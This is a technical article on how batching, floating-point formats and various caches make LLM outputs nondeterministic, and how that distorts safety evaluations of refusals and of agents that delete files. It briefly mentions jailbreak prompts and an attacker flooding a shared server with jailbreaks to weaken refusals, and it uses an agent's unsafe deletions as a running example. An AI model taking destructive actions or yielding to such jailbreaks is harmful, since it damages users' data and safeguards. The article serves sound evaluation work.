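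The two DeepSeek models reason at length before they answer, and their scores usually varied more than those of the other two. They could write up to 32,768 tokens, against 2,048 for the others, so there were many more places where a near-tie could occur. For the first DeepSeek model on MATH500, more than 90% of the texts diverged at some point under BF16, compared with only 2.2% under FP32. Agents also write long texts over many turns, so their results probably vary more like those of the reasoning models, although Yuan and colleagues didn't test any agents.

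Changing the number format alone can change a model's output. Du and Khan (2026), in *Greedy Decoding Is Not Precision-Invariant*, compared BF16 with FP16 on identical hardware and found that between 49% and 100% of prompts produced different output, depending on the model and test. If the two deletion teams served the same model in different formats, they should expect most of their long trajectories to differ.

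### Which tokens are vulnerable

In *Beyond Reproducibility*, Fu, Martínez and colleagues (2026) tested four models with 8 to 12 billion parameters on three Nvidia GPUs and a Huawei accelerator. They ran each of ten exam questions 50 times in batches of 2, 4, 8 and 16, alongside other randomly chosen questions. They recorded how much the probabilities of the ten most likely tokens varied at each position in the text, up to the point where the runs diverged.

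About 90% of these probabilities varied by less than 0.01%, and roughly 1% varied by as much as 5%. The large shifts occurred at probabilities between 0.2 and 0.8, while those near 0 and 1 hardly changed. The pattern was the same on all the hardware and in a further test on Gemma models with 270 million to 12 billion parameters.

The softmax function explains the pattern. The raw scores varied by similar amounts at every level of probability, but their effect on the probability depends on its starting point. If a token's score changes by a small amount Δz, its probability p changes by approximately

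Δp ≈ p(1 − p) Δz

The factor p(1 − p) is largest when p is one half. A shift of 0.125, like the one Qi and colleagues recorded, raises a token's probability from 50% to 53%, but only from 99.0% to 99.1% for a token that was already very likely.

For rare unsafe actions, the absolute change understates the effect. In the earlier disk example, the agent deleted files with a probability of 4.7% at temperature 1. The same shift of 0.125 would raise that to 5.3%, an increase of only 0.6 percentage points but an eighth of the original rate. Such shifts should go in both directions and mostly average out if the load fluctuates, but they might not on a machine with a constant load.

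Fu and colleagues suggest that a single run may be enough to estimate how sensitive a model is, since the token probabilities show where two tokens were almost equally likely. An evaluator could use this idea to choose which scenarios to repeat most, by saving the probabilities at the start of each tool call and looking for calls where a harmless command and a destructive one were almost equally likely.

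The two studies appear to disagree about batch size because they measured different things. Fu and colleagues changed the other requests on a single GPU and found more variation with larger batches. Yuan and colleagues changed the number of GPUs at a fixed batch size and found more variation when that size was smaller. Neither result is a good reason to choose a particular batch size for stable output.

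Numerical variation does not necessarily add noise to an evaluation that samples at a normal temperature. Yuan and colleagues argue that it does, and that tests in BF16 may need more runs. At temperature 0.7, with 16 runs per AIME'24 problem, the average scores of the two DeepSeek models varied across six BF16 configurations with standard deviations of 1.7 and 1.5 points. But sampling alone could produce about as much variation. If the variance of a single answer averages 0.1 across the problems, chance gives a standard deviation of √(0.1/480), or 1.4 points, over the 480 answers. With 64 runs per problem, chance gives 0.7 points, and the observed figures were 0.4 and 0.9. It is more likely that rounding differences change which text a seed produces, so that each configuration in effect draws new samples. This prevents exact replay but has little effect on an average over many runs.

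### Comparing the remedies

Invariant kernels are the most direct remedy and the only one here that both main open-source servers include. How much they slow the server varies greatly with the workload. Gond and colleagues found that SGLang's deterministic mode processed 24% to 36% fewer tokens per second when all the requests were available at the start, as they would be in many evaluations. Xin and colleagues measured the delay per token on larger models spread over four GPUs, in many cases with requests arriving over time. The delay rose to between 1.59 and 6.34 times its normal level in SGLang and between 2.83 and 10.3 times in vLLM. The worst cases include overloaded servers on which the queue kept growing, so an evaluator who can limit the number of simultaneous runs should see a smaller slowdown.

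Much of this slowdown may be avoidable. Xin and colleagues observed that many fast kernels are already batch-invariant, and that results vary because the server switches between kernels as the batch changes. Their system, Detent, finds the few values that control the switching and fixes them before the server starts. It gave identical results under every load they tested, with 1.04 to 1.17 times the normal delay. However, it requires someone to write the server's selection rules in a special language and tune the values for the expected traffic.

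Higher precision makes rounding errors too small to matter in most cases, instead of making them repeat. FP32 roughly doubles memory use and running time compared with BF16. Yuan and colleagues' LayerCast stores the model in 16 bits and converts each part to 32 bits just before calculating with it. This needs 34% less memory than full FP32, and fewer than 3.4% of texts diverged. The main advantage of higher precision is that it also covers changes in the type and number of GPUs, but it does not guarantee repeatability, and the tests stopped at 8 billion parameters. A variant from Du and Khan needs less computation because it recalculates only the last layer in FP32, when two tokens have close scores. It helped with small batches but not with batches of 8 or more.

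A third approach keeps the standard kernels and always gives them batches of the same shape. This works because most kernels process every row of a batch the same way, even if they would process a larger batch differently. The simplest version is to send one request at a time, which may be practical for 200 scenarios on a private machine but wastes most of a GPU's capacity. Zhao and colleagues process each new prompt alone, then use dummy requests to keep the batch at a constant size while generating text. Their system handled 15% to 324% more work than invariant kernels did. Qi and colleagues instead pad every prompt in a batch to a fixed width. In batches of four, this took 5% to 7% longer than standard vLLM, while vLLM's own invariant mode took more than twice as long as standard vLLM. They tested only dense models, which use all their parameters for every token, and many large models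 are not dense.

The last option, LLM-42, lets the server work normally and then checks the result. Gond and colleagues call this verified speculation. Suppose the server has a first token that is known to be repeatable.

1. It generates the next three tokens quickly, in whatever batch is available.
2. It runs the tokens through the model again in a single pass of fixed size, so that the sums always follow the same order.
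3. If the second pass gives the same three tokens, the server keeps them. If the passes first disagree at the second token, it keeps the first, takes the second from the checking pass and discards the third.
4. It replaces the stored intermediate results with those from the checking pass and continues from there.

The server checks 32 to 64 tokens of a request at once. Checking is much faster than generating because the model can process all the tokens in parallel. More than half of the requests needed no correction. When only one request in eleven had to be repeatable, LLM-42 produced 911 tokens per second, compared with 931 with no guarantee of repeatability and 415 in SGLang's deterministic mode.

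A safety evaluation, however, needs every request to be repeatable, and LLM-42 has lost its speed advantage in that case. Xin and colleagues moved LLM-42 to a newer version of SGLang, whose own deterministic mode had become much faster. Their throughput figures imply that, with all requests repeatable, SGLang's mode was about 1.9 times as fast as LLM-42 on short conversations and 1.1 times as fast on long documents. LLM-42 also can't reuse stored results between turns, a serious drawback for agents, which resend their growing history to the model at every turn.

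| Option | Same text under different load? | Same text on different GPUs? | Measured cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Invariant kernels | Yes | No | 24–36% lower throughput in Gond and colleagues; 1.59–10.3 times the delay per token in Xin and colleagues |
| Detent | Yes | No | 1.04–1.17 times the delay per token |
| FP32 | Usually | Usually | About twice the time and memory |
| Fixed batch shape | Yes | No | 5–7% more time in Qi and colleagues |
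| LLM-42 | Yes | No | Small if few requests need it, large if all do |

The third column matters most to a second team. Zhao and colleagues' guarantee does not cover changes in hardware, kernel version, number format or the number of GPUs that share a model, and the other exact methods have similar limits. *Accelerating the Mitigation of LLM Inference Nondeterminism Across GPU Architectures* (2026) likewise describes He's kernels as tied to the GPU's architecture. Two deterministic systems can also disagree. SGLang's deterministic mode and Detent were each perfectly repeatable on the mathematics problems, but their answers differed. SGLang scored 93.6% with Qwen3-30B and Detent scored 94.2% at higher load, a difference that chance could explain.

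### What vLLM and SGLang support

As of late November 2026, vLLM's *Batch Invariance* still described batch invariance as a beta feature. Users enable it by setting `VLLM_BATCH_INVARIANT=1`. It runs on Nvidia GPUs from the A100 generation onwards, several AMD Instinct accelerators and Intel GPUs. An earlier version of vLLM required the newer H100 generation, so hardware support depends on the installed release. A separate edition of vLLM covers Huawei's Atlas A2 and A3 products.

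The developers report verifying the feature on several models, including DeepSeek-V3 and R1, Qwen3 models of up to 30 billion parameters, Llama 3.1 and 3.2, and OpenAI's two gpt-oss models. Other models may work, but a team that evaluates one has to check for itself. When a model is spread over several GPUs, vLLM adds their partial results in a fixed order, except for some unusual model dimensions.

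SGLang's *Deterministic Inference* describes a similar mode, which users turn on with `--enable-deterministic-inference`. The mode works with six attention kernels for Nvidia, AMD, Intel and Huawei hardware. FlashInfer, which the server may select on Nvidia's Blackwell GPUs, can't reuse cached prefixes in this mode, so agent evaluations will usually run better with FlashAttention or Triton. The 2025 version supported only dense models, but the current instructions include an example with Qwen3-30B, which uses only some of its parameters for each token.

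SGLang's deterministic mode uses a sampling seed of 42 unless the request sets another. A team that runs a scenario 50 times at temperature 1 without varying the seed may therefore get the same response 50 times and report perfect consistency. Seeded outputs can also depend on the other requests in the batch. Xin and colleagues found that they changed in all 20 tests where another request used greedy decoding or top-p, but not when every request used plain temperature sampling. If a sampled agent and a greedy judge share a server, the judge's requests could change the agent's outputs on replay. Running them on separate servers avoids this.

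Evaluators should test whether the setting works. In a student project, *Batch-invariance*, Yang, In and Zhang (2025) tried vLLM's first implementation and found that none of the small models they tested was batch-invariant. The code has since changed, but checking it takes little effort. SGLang includes a test that counts distinct outputs, and the count should be one. Xin and colleagues use a stricter test that compares the probabilities of the first 16 tokens bit by bit while varying the other requests, the request's place in the batch and the amount of stored text. This catches numerical changes that haven't yet altered a token. For an agent, the test prompts should include some long histories from real trajectories, since short prompts may not trigger the same kernels.

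### Hosted models

Evaluators of hosted models can't use any of these remedies themselves. He reports that outputs from commercial APIs still vary at temperature 0, and providers' request settings don't control the batch, the number format or the type of GPU.

The team can still stop server load from biasing a comparison. If it tests one version of the agent on a quiet Sunday and another on a busy Monday, the load changes along with the version. Alternating the two versions scenario by scenario exposes both to roughly the same conditions and turns most of the load effect into noise.

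## Testing whether batching changes refusals

*A Paired Testing Protocol for Batch-Conditioned Refusal Robustness in LLM Serving* (Kadadekar, 2026) describes a way to test whether batching turns refusals into compliance or the reverse.

1. Send each safety prompt to the model twice at temperature 0, once alone and once in a batch with other requests, and label both responses.
2. Do the same with capability questions, such as multiple-choice science questions. These are controls. If their labels change as often as the safety labels do, batching disturbs the model's output in general and has no special effect on refusals.
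3. Have a person read the pairs whose labels differ and discard those where only the wording changed.
4. Count flips toward compliance and flips toward refusal separately. If ten prompts flip each way, the refusal rate stays the same even though the model now treats twenty prompts differently.

Evaluators should also send each prompt alone a second time as a control, because Qi and colleagues got different texts from some set-ups even when those set-ups processed one request at a time. If the model refuses in only one of the two solo runs, batch size can't explain the difference.

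Kadadekar reports four studies, all from one research project. They test batching only on vLLM and use single prompts without tools, so none of them tests an agent.

### Why the first result shrank

The first study locally tested three models with 1 to 3 billion parameters, in batches of up to 32. The safety prompts included harmful requests from AdvBench, jailbreaks (prompts worded to get around a model's refusals), questions that test for social bias, and TruthfulQA questions, which invite common misconceptions. Safety labels changed in 0.51% of comparisons and capability labels in 0.14%. Sending the prompts as a single list, so that they reached the server together, produced nearly the same pattern, so the timing of the requests is unlikely to be the cause.

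Most of the safety flips were labelling errors rather than changes in behaviour. A program labelled the responses to harmful requests by searching for phrases such as "I cannot", so it could mistake a refusal in unfamiliar words for compliance. According to *Technical Report 138 v2* (2026), 5 of 49 flips came from one prompt where the model wrote "can't" or "won't" with a curly apostrophe and the program recognised only straight ones. A reviewer then read 63 candidate cases and judged 17 (27%) to be genuine. *Conclusive Report 138-143* starts from an automated rate of about 0.6%, and 27% of that is 0.16%. Starting from 0.51% would give 0.14%, so the second decimal place is uncertain.

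The corrected safety rate is about the same as the capability rate. The capability labels probably needed less correction because they came from matching the letter of a multiple-choice answer, which rewording rarely affects. There is therefore little support left for the original finding that batching affects safety more than capability.

The correction is uncertain because only one person did the review, and nobody measured whether a second reviewer would agree. The reviewer also read only the changed cases, which can remove false flips but can't find missed ones, such as a response that begins "I cannot" in both conditions but then gives harmful instructions in one.

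The comparison also depends on what counts as a safety prompt. Of the 44 flips left after the apostrophe fix, 12 were on jailbreaks, 16 on bias questions and 16 on TruthfulQA. *Technical Report 138 v2* counts TruthfulQA as a safety test, while Kadadekar's appendix lists it among the capability controls. Moving TruthfulQA between categories would change both rates, so evaluators should categorize every prompt before counting flips.

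### Why some models flip more than others

The second study, Banterhearts Research Lab's *Technical Report 141* (2026), extended the test to 15 models with 360 million to 3.8 billion parameters. Each model answered 468 safety prompts and 485 capability questions alone and in batches of 2, 4, 8, 16 and 32. Safety labels flipped in 0.75% of comparisons and capability labels in 0.80%, a ratio of 0.94, so the excess of safety flips in the local test did not generalise.

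These rates come from automated labels that nobody checked by hand. If only 27% of the safety flips were genuine here too, the true average would be about 0.2%.

Safety flip rates ranged from zero for TinyLlama to 2.39% for Phi-2. The Lab first thought that the safety training method explained the difference. It compared four methods: reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF); supervised fine-tuning (SFT) on example answers; direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains on pairs of better and worse answers; and distillation, in which a model learns to imitate a larger one. With seven models, the training method appeared to matter (p = 0.008). But three of the four methods had only one model each, and the analysis treated thousands of responses from the same few models as independent evidence. One unstable model, Phi-3.5-mini, made SFT look fragile.

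With three or four models per method, the difference disappeared (p = 0.942). The SFT models alone covered the whole range from 0% to 2.39%. Fifteen models are still too few to rule out a modest effect of training method.

Output instability was a better predictor of the safety flip rate, with a correlation of 0.91. It is the share of responses whose text changed at all between the solo and batched conditions. The table shows nine of the models.

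| Model | Training method | Responses with changed text | Safety labels flipped |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-2 | SFT | 42.9% | 2.39% |
| Phi-3.5-mini | SFT | 25.0% | 1.11% |
| Qwen 2.5 3B | RLHF | 13.9% | 0.68% |
| StableLM 2 1.6B | DPO | 13.3% | 0.38% |
| Qwen 2.5 1.5B | RLHF | 9.4% | 0.98% |
| SmolLM2 1.7B | Distilled | 7.5% | 0.38% |
| TinyLlama 1.1B | SFT | 6.4% | 0.00% |
| Llama 3.2 1B | RLHF | 6.1% | 0.47% |
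| OLMo 2 1B | SFT | 2.1% | 0.17% |

Part of this correlation is arithmetic. A label can't flip unless the text changes, so a model's flip rate equals its rate of changed text multiplied by the share of those changes that flip the label. The rate of changed text varied twentyfold between models, while the share that flipped the label varied much less, from about 3% to 10% in the seven models first tested. Models trained by the same method can differ greatly in how often their text changes, so the training method predicts little.

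The correlation is still useful because an evaluator can compare two texts without a judge. They can run a few hundred prompts individually and in a batch, then check refusals closely only if many of the texts differ. But a low flip rate isn't always reassuring. StableLM 2 and SmolLM2 rarely refused anything, so there were few refusals for batching to remove.

Larger models may flip less. Three models with 7 to 15 billion parameters, which the Lab tested separately, had an average flip rate of 0.34%. Within the Qwen 2.5 family, the rate fell from 0.98% at 1.5 billion parameters to 0.30% at 14.8 billion. That trend is based on four models, all far smaller than the leading models that run agents today.

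The direction of the flips was not consistent. In the local test, 26 of the 44 flips were toward unsafe answers, a split that chance could easily produce. In the extension, 159 flips were toward refusal and 81 toward compliance. For the three models that both studies tested, 36 of the extension's flips were toward refusal and 7 toward compliance. The two studies used different GPUs, so the direction in which a model's answers flip may depend on the hardware. The extension's counts overstate the evidence, because a prompt that flipped at all five batch sizes counted five times.

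### What a null result can exclude

The third study tested whether the content of the other requests in a batch matters. An attacker might flood a shared server with jailbreaks to try to weaken the model's refusals to other people. An evaluation could also create unusual batches by accident, since it may send hundreds of harmful prompts at once, whereas a public service mixes such prompts with ordinary requests.

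In Banterhearts Research Lab's *Technical Report 143* (2026), the three models from the local test each answered 468 safety prompts, both alone and in batches with seven other requests. The other seven were harmless requests, jailbreaks, a mixture of the two, or prompts that models usually refuse. In every type of batch, each model's refusal rate stayed within 1.06 percentage points of its solo rate. Kadadekar describes this as no aggregate effect at a sensitivity of 4.7 points.

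That sensitivity is the minimum detectable effect (MDE), the smallest true difference that a test of a given size would usually detect. "Usually" conventionally means in 80% of repetitions, with a 5% risk of a false alarm when there is no difference. For two separate groups of n prompts with a refusal rate near p, it is approximately

MDE ≈ 2.8 × √(2p(1 − p) / n)

The factor 2.8 is the sum of 1.96, for the 5% risk of a false positive, and 0.84, for the 80% chance of detection. With a refusal rate of 73.7% and 1,404 responses per condition, the formula gives 4.7 points. A null result from such a test makes a drop of 10 points very unlikely, but it can't show that the effect is zero, because the test would usually miss a drop of 2 points.

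However, this formula is for two separate groups of prompts, and here the same prompts went through every condition. In a paired test, a prompt with the same label both times adds no noise, so the sensitivity depends on d, the share of labels that changed:

MDE ≈ 2.8 × √(d / n)

Only 10 of the 1,404 labels changed between the solo condition and the batches with jailbreaks. That makes d, the share of labels that changed, about 0.7% and the minimum detectable effect (MDE) about 0.6 points. The test could therefore detect much smaller effects than the figure of 4.7 points.

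The paired results do show a small effect. The average safety score was 0.26 to 1.02 points lower (95% interval) when prompts were batched with jailbreaks than when they ran alone. Scores were also lower in the other three kinds of batch, with intervals that excluded zero. But harmless prompts in the batch lowered the score about as much as jailbreaks did, so the null result still holds for the batch's content. Being in a batch at all may have slightly reduced refusals on this machine.

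A more serious weakness is that the Lab could confirm the intended requests had shared a batch in only 22.1% of the cases it checked. If all the others ran alone, the measured effect would be less than a quarter of the effect among requests that did share a batch. A sensitivity of 4.7 points would then correspond to about 21 points among those requests, and the largest drop that the paired intervals allow, 1.2 points, would correspond to about 5.

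Kadadekar also reports that 28 of the 31 flips in this study were toward unsafe answers, but there are several reasons to treat this result with caution.

- The count leaves out the batches filled with prompts that models usually refuse, where the split was 8 to 3.
- The flips are not independent. The Lab's comparisons between batches imply that at least 6 prompts flipped beside both harmless requests and jailbreaks, and that the 31 flips involve at most 19 different combinations of model and prompt.
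- The Lab added the test of direction after it had seen the data.
- Nobody reviewed these flips by hand, and most of those in the local test turned out to be false.

The extension's results also tended in the opposite direction. The 28 flips are a good reason to count flips in each direction in the next test, but they don't establish that batching weakens refusals.

### Switching the kernels

The fourth study was an ablation, an experiment that removes or replaces one component to see its effect. It ran 55 cases whose labels had flipped in the local test, each alone and in a batch, on an Nvidia H100 GPU. With vLLM's standard kernels, 22 labels flipped and 25 texts changed. With batch-invariant kernels, no labels or texts changed.

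This is the strongest result of the four. The unchanged texts are better evidence than the unchanged labels, because comparing texts doesn't depend on the program that misread so many refusals. The prompts, models and GPU were the same in both modes, so the standard kernels must have caused the differences in these cases.

Kadadekar chose 55 cases that had already flipped once, so the 22 that flipped again do not give a general flip rate of 40%. Banterhearts' *Technical Report 138 Study D Addendum* (2026) shows that only 4 of the 22 were on jailbreaks, while 10 were on bias questions and 8 on TruthfulQA, so they are not 22 harmful responses. The other 33 cases did not flip again on the H100, so a list of fragile prompts from one machine may not apply to another.

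Invariant kernels make the solo and batched responses agree, but they don't preserve the responses the standard kernels gave. When the prompts ran alone, 24 of the 55 responses got the top score with standard kernels and 27 did with invariant ones. A team that switches kernels between two evaluations could therefore change a few borderline labels. The ablation covers only one version of vLLM, one type of GPU and three small models.

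### From refusals to agents

For the 200 deletion scenarios, a flip rate of 0.16% means an average of 0.32 flips between two serving conditions. About 73% of comparisons would have no flips, and a single flip would change the deletion rate by half a percentage point. The two teams' results differ by six scenarios. Even Phi-2's rate of 2.39% would produce only about five flips on average, so batching could explain the gap only if slightly more flips than average occurred and all went in the same direction.

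The local test also compared quantized versions of each model, which store the weights in fewer bits. On 55 refusal prompts, the safety score of Qwen 2.5 1.5B fell from 80% in the least compressed version to 20% in the most compressed one. The two deletion teams should therefore check that they ran the same version of the weights before they investigate batch sizes.

The calculation for the 200 scenarios treats each one as a single decision, but an agent makes many. In the first seven models of the extension, where responses were at most 256 tokens long, batching changed the text of about 12% of them. If each turn of a 20-turn run had an independent 12% chance of changing, 92% of runs would contain at least one change. In an agent's run, unlike in a refusal test, a changed response can alter every later turn.

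Longer outputs may also be more likely to flip. In all seven models, responses that flipped took longer to generate on average than stable ones (813 milliseconds against 332 for Qwen 2.5 1.5B). But borderline prompts might lead to longer answers whatever the batch size.

None of this shows that an agent's unsafe-action rate would change much, because a new path might avoid a deletion as often as it leads to one.

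A two-stage test could measure the effect. In the first stage, evaluators cut real trajectories off just before each tool call and have the model choose the next action three times, twice alone and once in a batch. Every condition starts from the same history, so this stage measures how often batching changes a single action. In the second stage, the agent attempts whole scenarios under the same three conditions, starting each time from an identical copy of the sandbox. It also attempts ordinary tasks, as a control for changes in capability.

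If batching changes few unsafe actions in the first stage but many deletion labels in the second, small differences are growing over the course of the trajectory. Repeating the second stage with batch-invariant kernels would show whether the server causes them, since any differences that remain should come from the tools or the sandbox.

This test needs far fewer scenarios to measure the flip rate than to detect a shift in the deletion rate. If 10% of the labels flipped, a test with 200 scenarios would show about 20 flips, but it could detect a shift in the deletion rate only if the shift were about 6 percentage points or more.

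## Deciding what may be cached

When a model is sent the same history twice, the server may process the whole history the first time and reuse stored results for most of it the second time. The evaluation software may also skip the model and return an answer it saved earlier. An agent evaluation can contain four kinds of cache: intermediate results on the server, whole model responses in the evaluation software, answers that a semantic cache shares between similar prompts, and recorded results from tools or websites.

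### The server's KV cache

For each token, a model computes lists of numbers called keys and values, which it uses to process later tokens. The KV cache stores them. With prefix caching, a server also reuses them across requests. If a new prompt begins with text the server has already processed, as happens on every turn after the first in an agent's run, the server computes keys and values only for the rest.

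Reuse can change the order in which the server adds numbers, which can change the rounding. Thinking Machines Lab gives the example of an attention kernel that sums over blocks of up to 32 tokens and handles 80 cached tokens separately from 48 new ones.

- With the cache, the blocks cover tokens 1–32, 33–64, 65–80, 81–112 and 113–128, which makes five.
- Without the cache, they cover tokens 1–32, 33–64, 65–96 and 97–128, which makes four.

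Tokens 70 and 90 share a block only in the uncached case, so the partial sums can round differently than in the cached case. Writing the new keys and values into the cache before the attention kernel runs fixes this, because the kernel then always reads one continuous sequence.

*Same Request, Different Answer* (2026) measured how prefix caching affects agents by running 80 multi-turn tool-use tasks on vLLM and on llama.cpp, a program for running models on local hardware. The models had 7 to 14 billion parameters, and the server used greedy decoding and processed one request at a time. With prefix caching off, repeated runs matched at every token in all ten configurations. Turning caching on changed between 36% and 91% of the trajectories, usually within the first few requests.

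Quantization increased the effect of caching on llama.cpp. For a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model, caching changed 37% of trajectories with 16-bit weights and 83% with 4-bit weights. Most of the increase came from the arithmetic that llama.cpp uses for compressed weights. When the experimenters converted the 4-bit weights back to a 16-bit file, caching changed 33% of trajectories.

llama.cpp also has a second cache, on by default, that stores whole conversation states and looks for the one most similar to a new prompt. With this store on, repeating the same cached run changed 31 of 80 trajectories, and with it off, only 1. An agent's behaviour in one scenario can therefore depend on which scenarios the server processed earlier. Switching the store off (through the `--cache-ram` option) raised the average time per request from 0.290 to 0.305 seconds, while recomputing every prompt took 0.871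 seconds. On vLLM, which has no such store, starting a fresh server for each pass removed all the differences between repeats.

### Does prefix caching change the score?

Three studies checked whether the changed text also changed answers. *Same Request, Different Answer* and Verma's *Inference for Reasoning Models* (2026) used school mathematics problems. Lorup's *Stage-Replay Divergence Follows the KV Cache* (2026) used 200 graduate-level science questions and compared continuing from the live cache with recomputing the same text.

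| Study | Responses with changed text | Answers that switched between right and wrong | Size of the net change in accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Same Request, Different Answer* | 3.5–48% | 1.5% | 0.5 points |
| Verma | 34–47% | 2.2–4.9% | 0–0.9 points |
| Lorup | 83% | 10% | 1 point |

None of the net changes was distinguishable from chance. By contrast, Chodavarapu and Xu (2026), in *The Illusion of Equivalence*, found higher accuracy with caching in 8 of 9 conditions. But they switched off the cache within each response, which servers rarely do, and cut responses off at 128 tokens. At that limit, the Qwen model Verma tested failed to finish 99% of its answers to the same set of problems. The accuracy difference may therefore partly reflect which answers fit within the limit.

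All these scores come from single questions. The agents in *Same Request, Different Answer* completed too few tasks to show an effect on success, and nobody counted unsafe actions. If 2% of deletion labels switched, 4 of the 200 scenarios would change, probably in both directions. The rate could be higher for agents, whose trajectories diverge more often than single answers do.

Lorup's experiment also exposes a problem with replaying part of a trajectory. Each method gave the same continuation every time, but the two gave different continuations for 166 of the 200 questions. An evaluator who cuts run 117 just before the deletion and feeds the text back to the model may therefore get the same next action every time, but not the one the agent took. Lorup then swapped the stored keys and values between the two methods. In all 67 tested cases where the continuations differed, the continuation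 changed to match the method the cache came from. With 32-bit arithmetic, the continuations no longer differed.

To estimate a rate, evaluators can leave prefix caching on, since users will normally have it on too. For exact replay on their own server, they should turn it off or use invariant kernels that also cover cached prefixes. When they test whether batching changes an agent's next action, they should use the same cache setting and starting state in every condition.

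### Prefix caching on hosted models

OpenAI caches prompts by default. On GPT-5.6 and later models, evaluators can prevent this by setting `prompt_cache_options.mode` to `explicit` and marking no breakpoints, which show where a reusable prefix ends. They can't clear the cache themselves. A request can reuse a cached prefix only if it reaches a machine that holds that prefix. Anthropic's *Prompt caching* describes a cache that users request with a `cache_control` field and that lasts five minutes or an hour after its last use. Evaluation software may add that field for the user.

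Anthropic promises that a cached response is identical to an uncached one. OpenAI says only that caching does not change how the model generates its output, and that identical requests may still get different answers. Results from open-weight models show that cached and uncached outputs aren't automatically identical, although a provider could make them so with suitable kernels. Outsiders can't easily check Anthropic's promise, because its recent models don't accept temperature 0.

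Both companies report how many input tokens came from the cache, in the fields `cached_tokens` and `cache_read_input_tokens`. Evaluators should save these counts for every request. Caching can be on even when the count is missing. In *Same Request, Different Answer*, vLLM left the field empty while its log showed cache hit rates of 87% to 99%.

### Saved responses and false replication

A response cache is part of the evaluation software. It saves the model's complete answer under a key built from the request, and returns that answer if the same request comes again, without calling the model. This is useful for testing a new judge, because any change in the labels must then come from the judge. It is dangerous for repeated runs, because they would reuse the saved answers instead of getting new ones from the model.

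Suppose the first deletion team wants five runs of each of its 200 scenarios, but the last four come from the cache. The team has 1,000 records and 40 deletions, still a rate of 4%. The standard error of a rate p from n independent runs is

SE = √(p(1 − p) / n)

With n = 1,000 this gives 0.62 percentage points, but the team has only 200 independent runs, for which it gives 1.39. The 95% interval should run from about 1.3% to 6.7%, and the team would report 2.8% to 5.2%. If the second team made the same mistake, the gap between 4% and 7% would look like 2.9 standard errors when it is really 1.3. (Even five fresh runs per scenario would justify the smaller error only if every scenario had the same chance of a deletion.)

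Agents can also produce partial copies. The key usually includes the message history, so a cached first response leads to the same first tool call. If the tool returns exactly the same result, the next request matches too, and the whole trajectory may replay. If the result contains a new timestamp, the key changes and the later turns are fresh. The runs then share a beginning and may share an outcome. For k runs of each of n scenarios, with correlation ρ between the outcomes of runs of the same scenario, the standard error becomes

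SE = √(p(1 − p)(1 + (k − 1)ρ) / (nk))

Complete copies have ρ = 1, which gives 1.39 points again. With ρ = 0.5, the result is 1.07.

Evaluation frameworks differ in what they put in the cache key. The UK AI Security Institute's *Caching* describes the response cache in Inspect, the institute's evaluation framework. Users have to turn the cache on. Its key contains the model name and address, the message history, the generation settings, the tools and the epoch number (an epoch is one repeat of the evaluation). Five epochs in one evaluation therefore produce five separate responses. But if a team runs the same evaluation again within a week, the default cache lifetime, each epoch gets the response saved from the same epoch of the earlier run. Setting `per_epoch=False` lets epochs share saved responses even within one evaluation.

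Promptfoo, another evaluation tool, follows a similar rule and keeps cache entries for 14 days by default. Its documentation recommends combining `--repeat` with `--no-cache` to get fresh calls. Strands Agents' *Result Caching* describes a riskier design, where an optional store saves a test's whole result under the test's name alone. A team that reuses the store after changing the model would get the old model's trajectories. Inspect has a milder form of this problem when a model name is an alias, because the name in the key stays the same after the provider points it to a new version. UK AISI therefore recommends using names that include a version date.

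Copied responses are easy to find in stored trajectories. Long responses sampled at temperature 1 almost never match word for word, so an exact repeat suggests copying. A repeated response ID from the provider is stronger evidence, as is a response that arrives almost instantly and uses no billed tokens.

### Semantic caches

A semantic cache returns a saved answer when a new prompt is similar enough to an old one. The system described in *A Generative Caching System for Large Language Models* (2025) turns each prompt into a vector, a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and compares it with the vectors of earlier prompts. If the similarity of the closest match exceeds a threshold, the system returns the answer to that earlier prompt.

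Safety scenarios are a bad fit for semantic caching because evaluators often change one decisive detail and keep the rest. "Free some space; the old backups can go" and "Free some space; the old backups must stay" are similar but call for opposite actions. A semantic cache may return the same command for both. *Generative Caching for Structurally Similar Prompts and Responses* (2025) tested prompts that shared a structure but differed in their details. Every answer that GPTCache, a widely used semantic cache, returned from storage was wrong. A cache that required an exact match returned no stored answers.

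Some newer designs limit the error. *Semantic Caches for LLM Web Services Leave Their Error Budget Unspent* (2026) discusses vCache, which lets the user set a maximum rate of wrong answers. A limit that suits a web service may still be too high for measuring rare events. At 2%, the cache could answer wrongly in 4 of 200 single-request scenarios, which is half the number of the first team's deletions.

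Evaluators should turn semantic caching off unless it is part of the product under test. If it is, they should empty the cache before each pass and randomize the order of the scenarios, because the first prompt to arrive can determine the answer to later ones. To detect a hidden semantic cache, they can ask the model to repeat a random number, then send the same request with a different number. If the old number comes back, the response probably didn't come from the model.

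### Recorded tool results

Websites change, so a search that returns a harmless page today may return nothing next month. Evaluators can record the result of each tool call and return it when the agent makes the same call again. *StableToolBench* (2024) did this for a test of tool use and keyed each recording by the tool's category and name, the function called and the arguments.

A recording only contains responses to calls that an agent has already made. If the recorded agent opened the first search result and the new agent opens the third, the recording has no page to return. The evaluator then has several options, each of which can bias the score.

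- Calling the real tool, as *StableToolBench* does first, keeps the scenario realistic. But the agent may then see a mixture of old and new information, and the call may have real consequences.
- A language model can invent a plausible result. *GroupTravelBench* (2026), a test of travel-planning agents, gives the model the eight most similar recordings as examples. It logs the invented results separately so that evaluators can replace them with real ones later.
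- The system can return an error. *Firefly* (2026) does so when no recording is close enough, and uses a model when only a minor detail differs. An error is repeatable, but it may push the agent towards an action it would not otherwise have tried.
- The system can stop the run, which is right for exact replay but leaves gaps in an estimate of a rate.

Missing recordings may be common. In *Firefly*, 78.9% of the results that reached the agent were exact copies of real ones. If each call independently had the same chance of returning an exact copy, only 9% of runs with ten calls would consist entirely of exact copies.

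Dropping the stopped runs can bias the results, because an agent that does something unusual is the most likely to leave the recorded path. Suppose 20 of 200 runs stop and the agent deletes files in 6 of the other 180. The observed rate is 3.3%, but the rate with complete recordings could be from 3% (6 of 200) to 13% (26 of 200). The team should report that range, or extend the recordings and rerun the stopped scenarios.

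Recordings also fail when an action changes the environment. If the agent lists a folder, deletes a file and lists the folder again, a cache keyed on the tool and its arguments returns the first listing both times. The agent may conclude that the deletion failed and try a stronger command. Recordings therefore suit web pages and other read-only sources. Tools that change files or databases need a real sandbox that starts from the same state each time.

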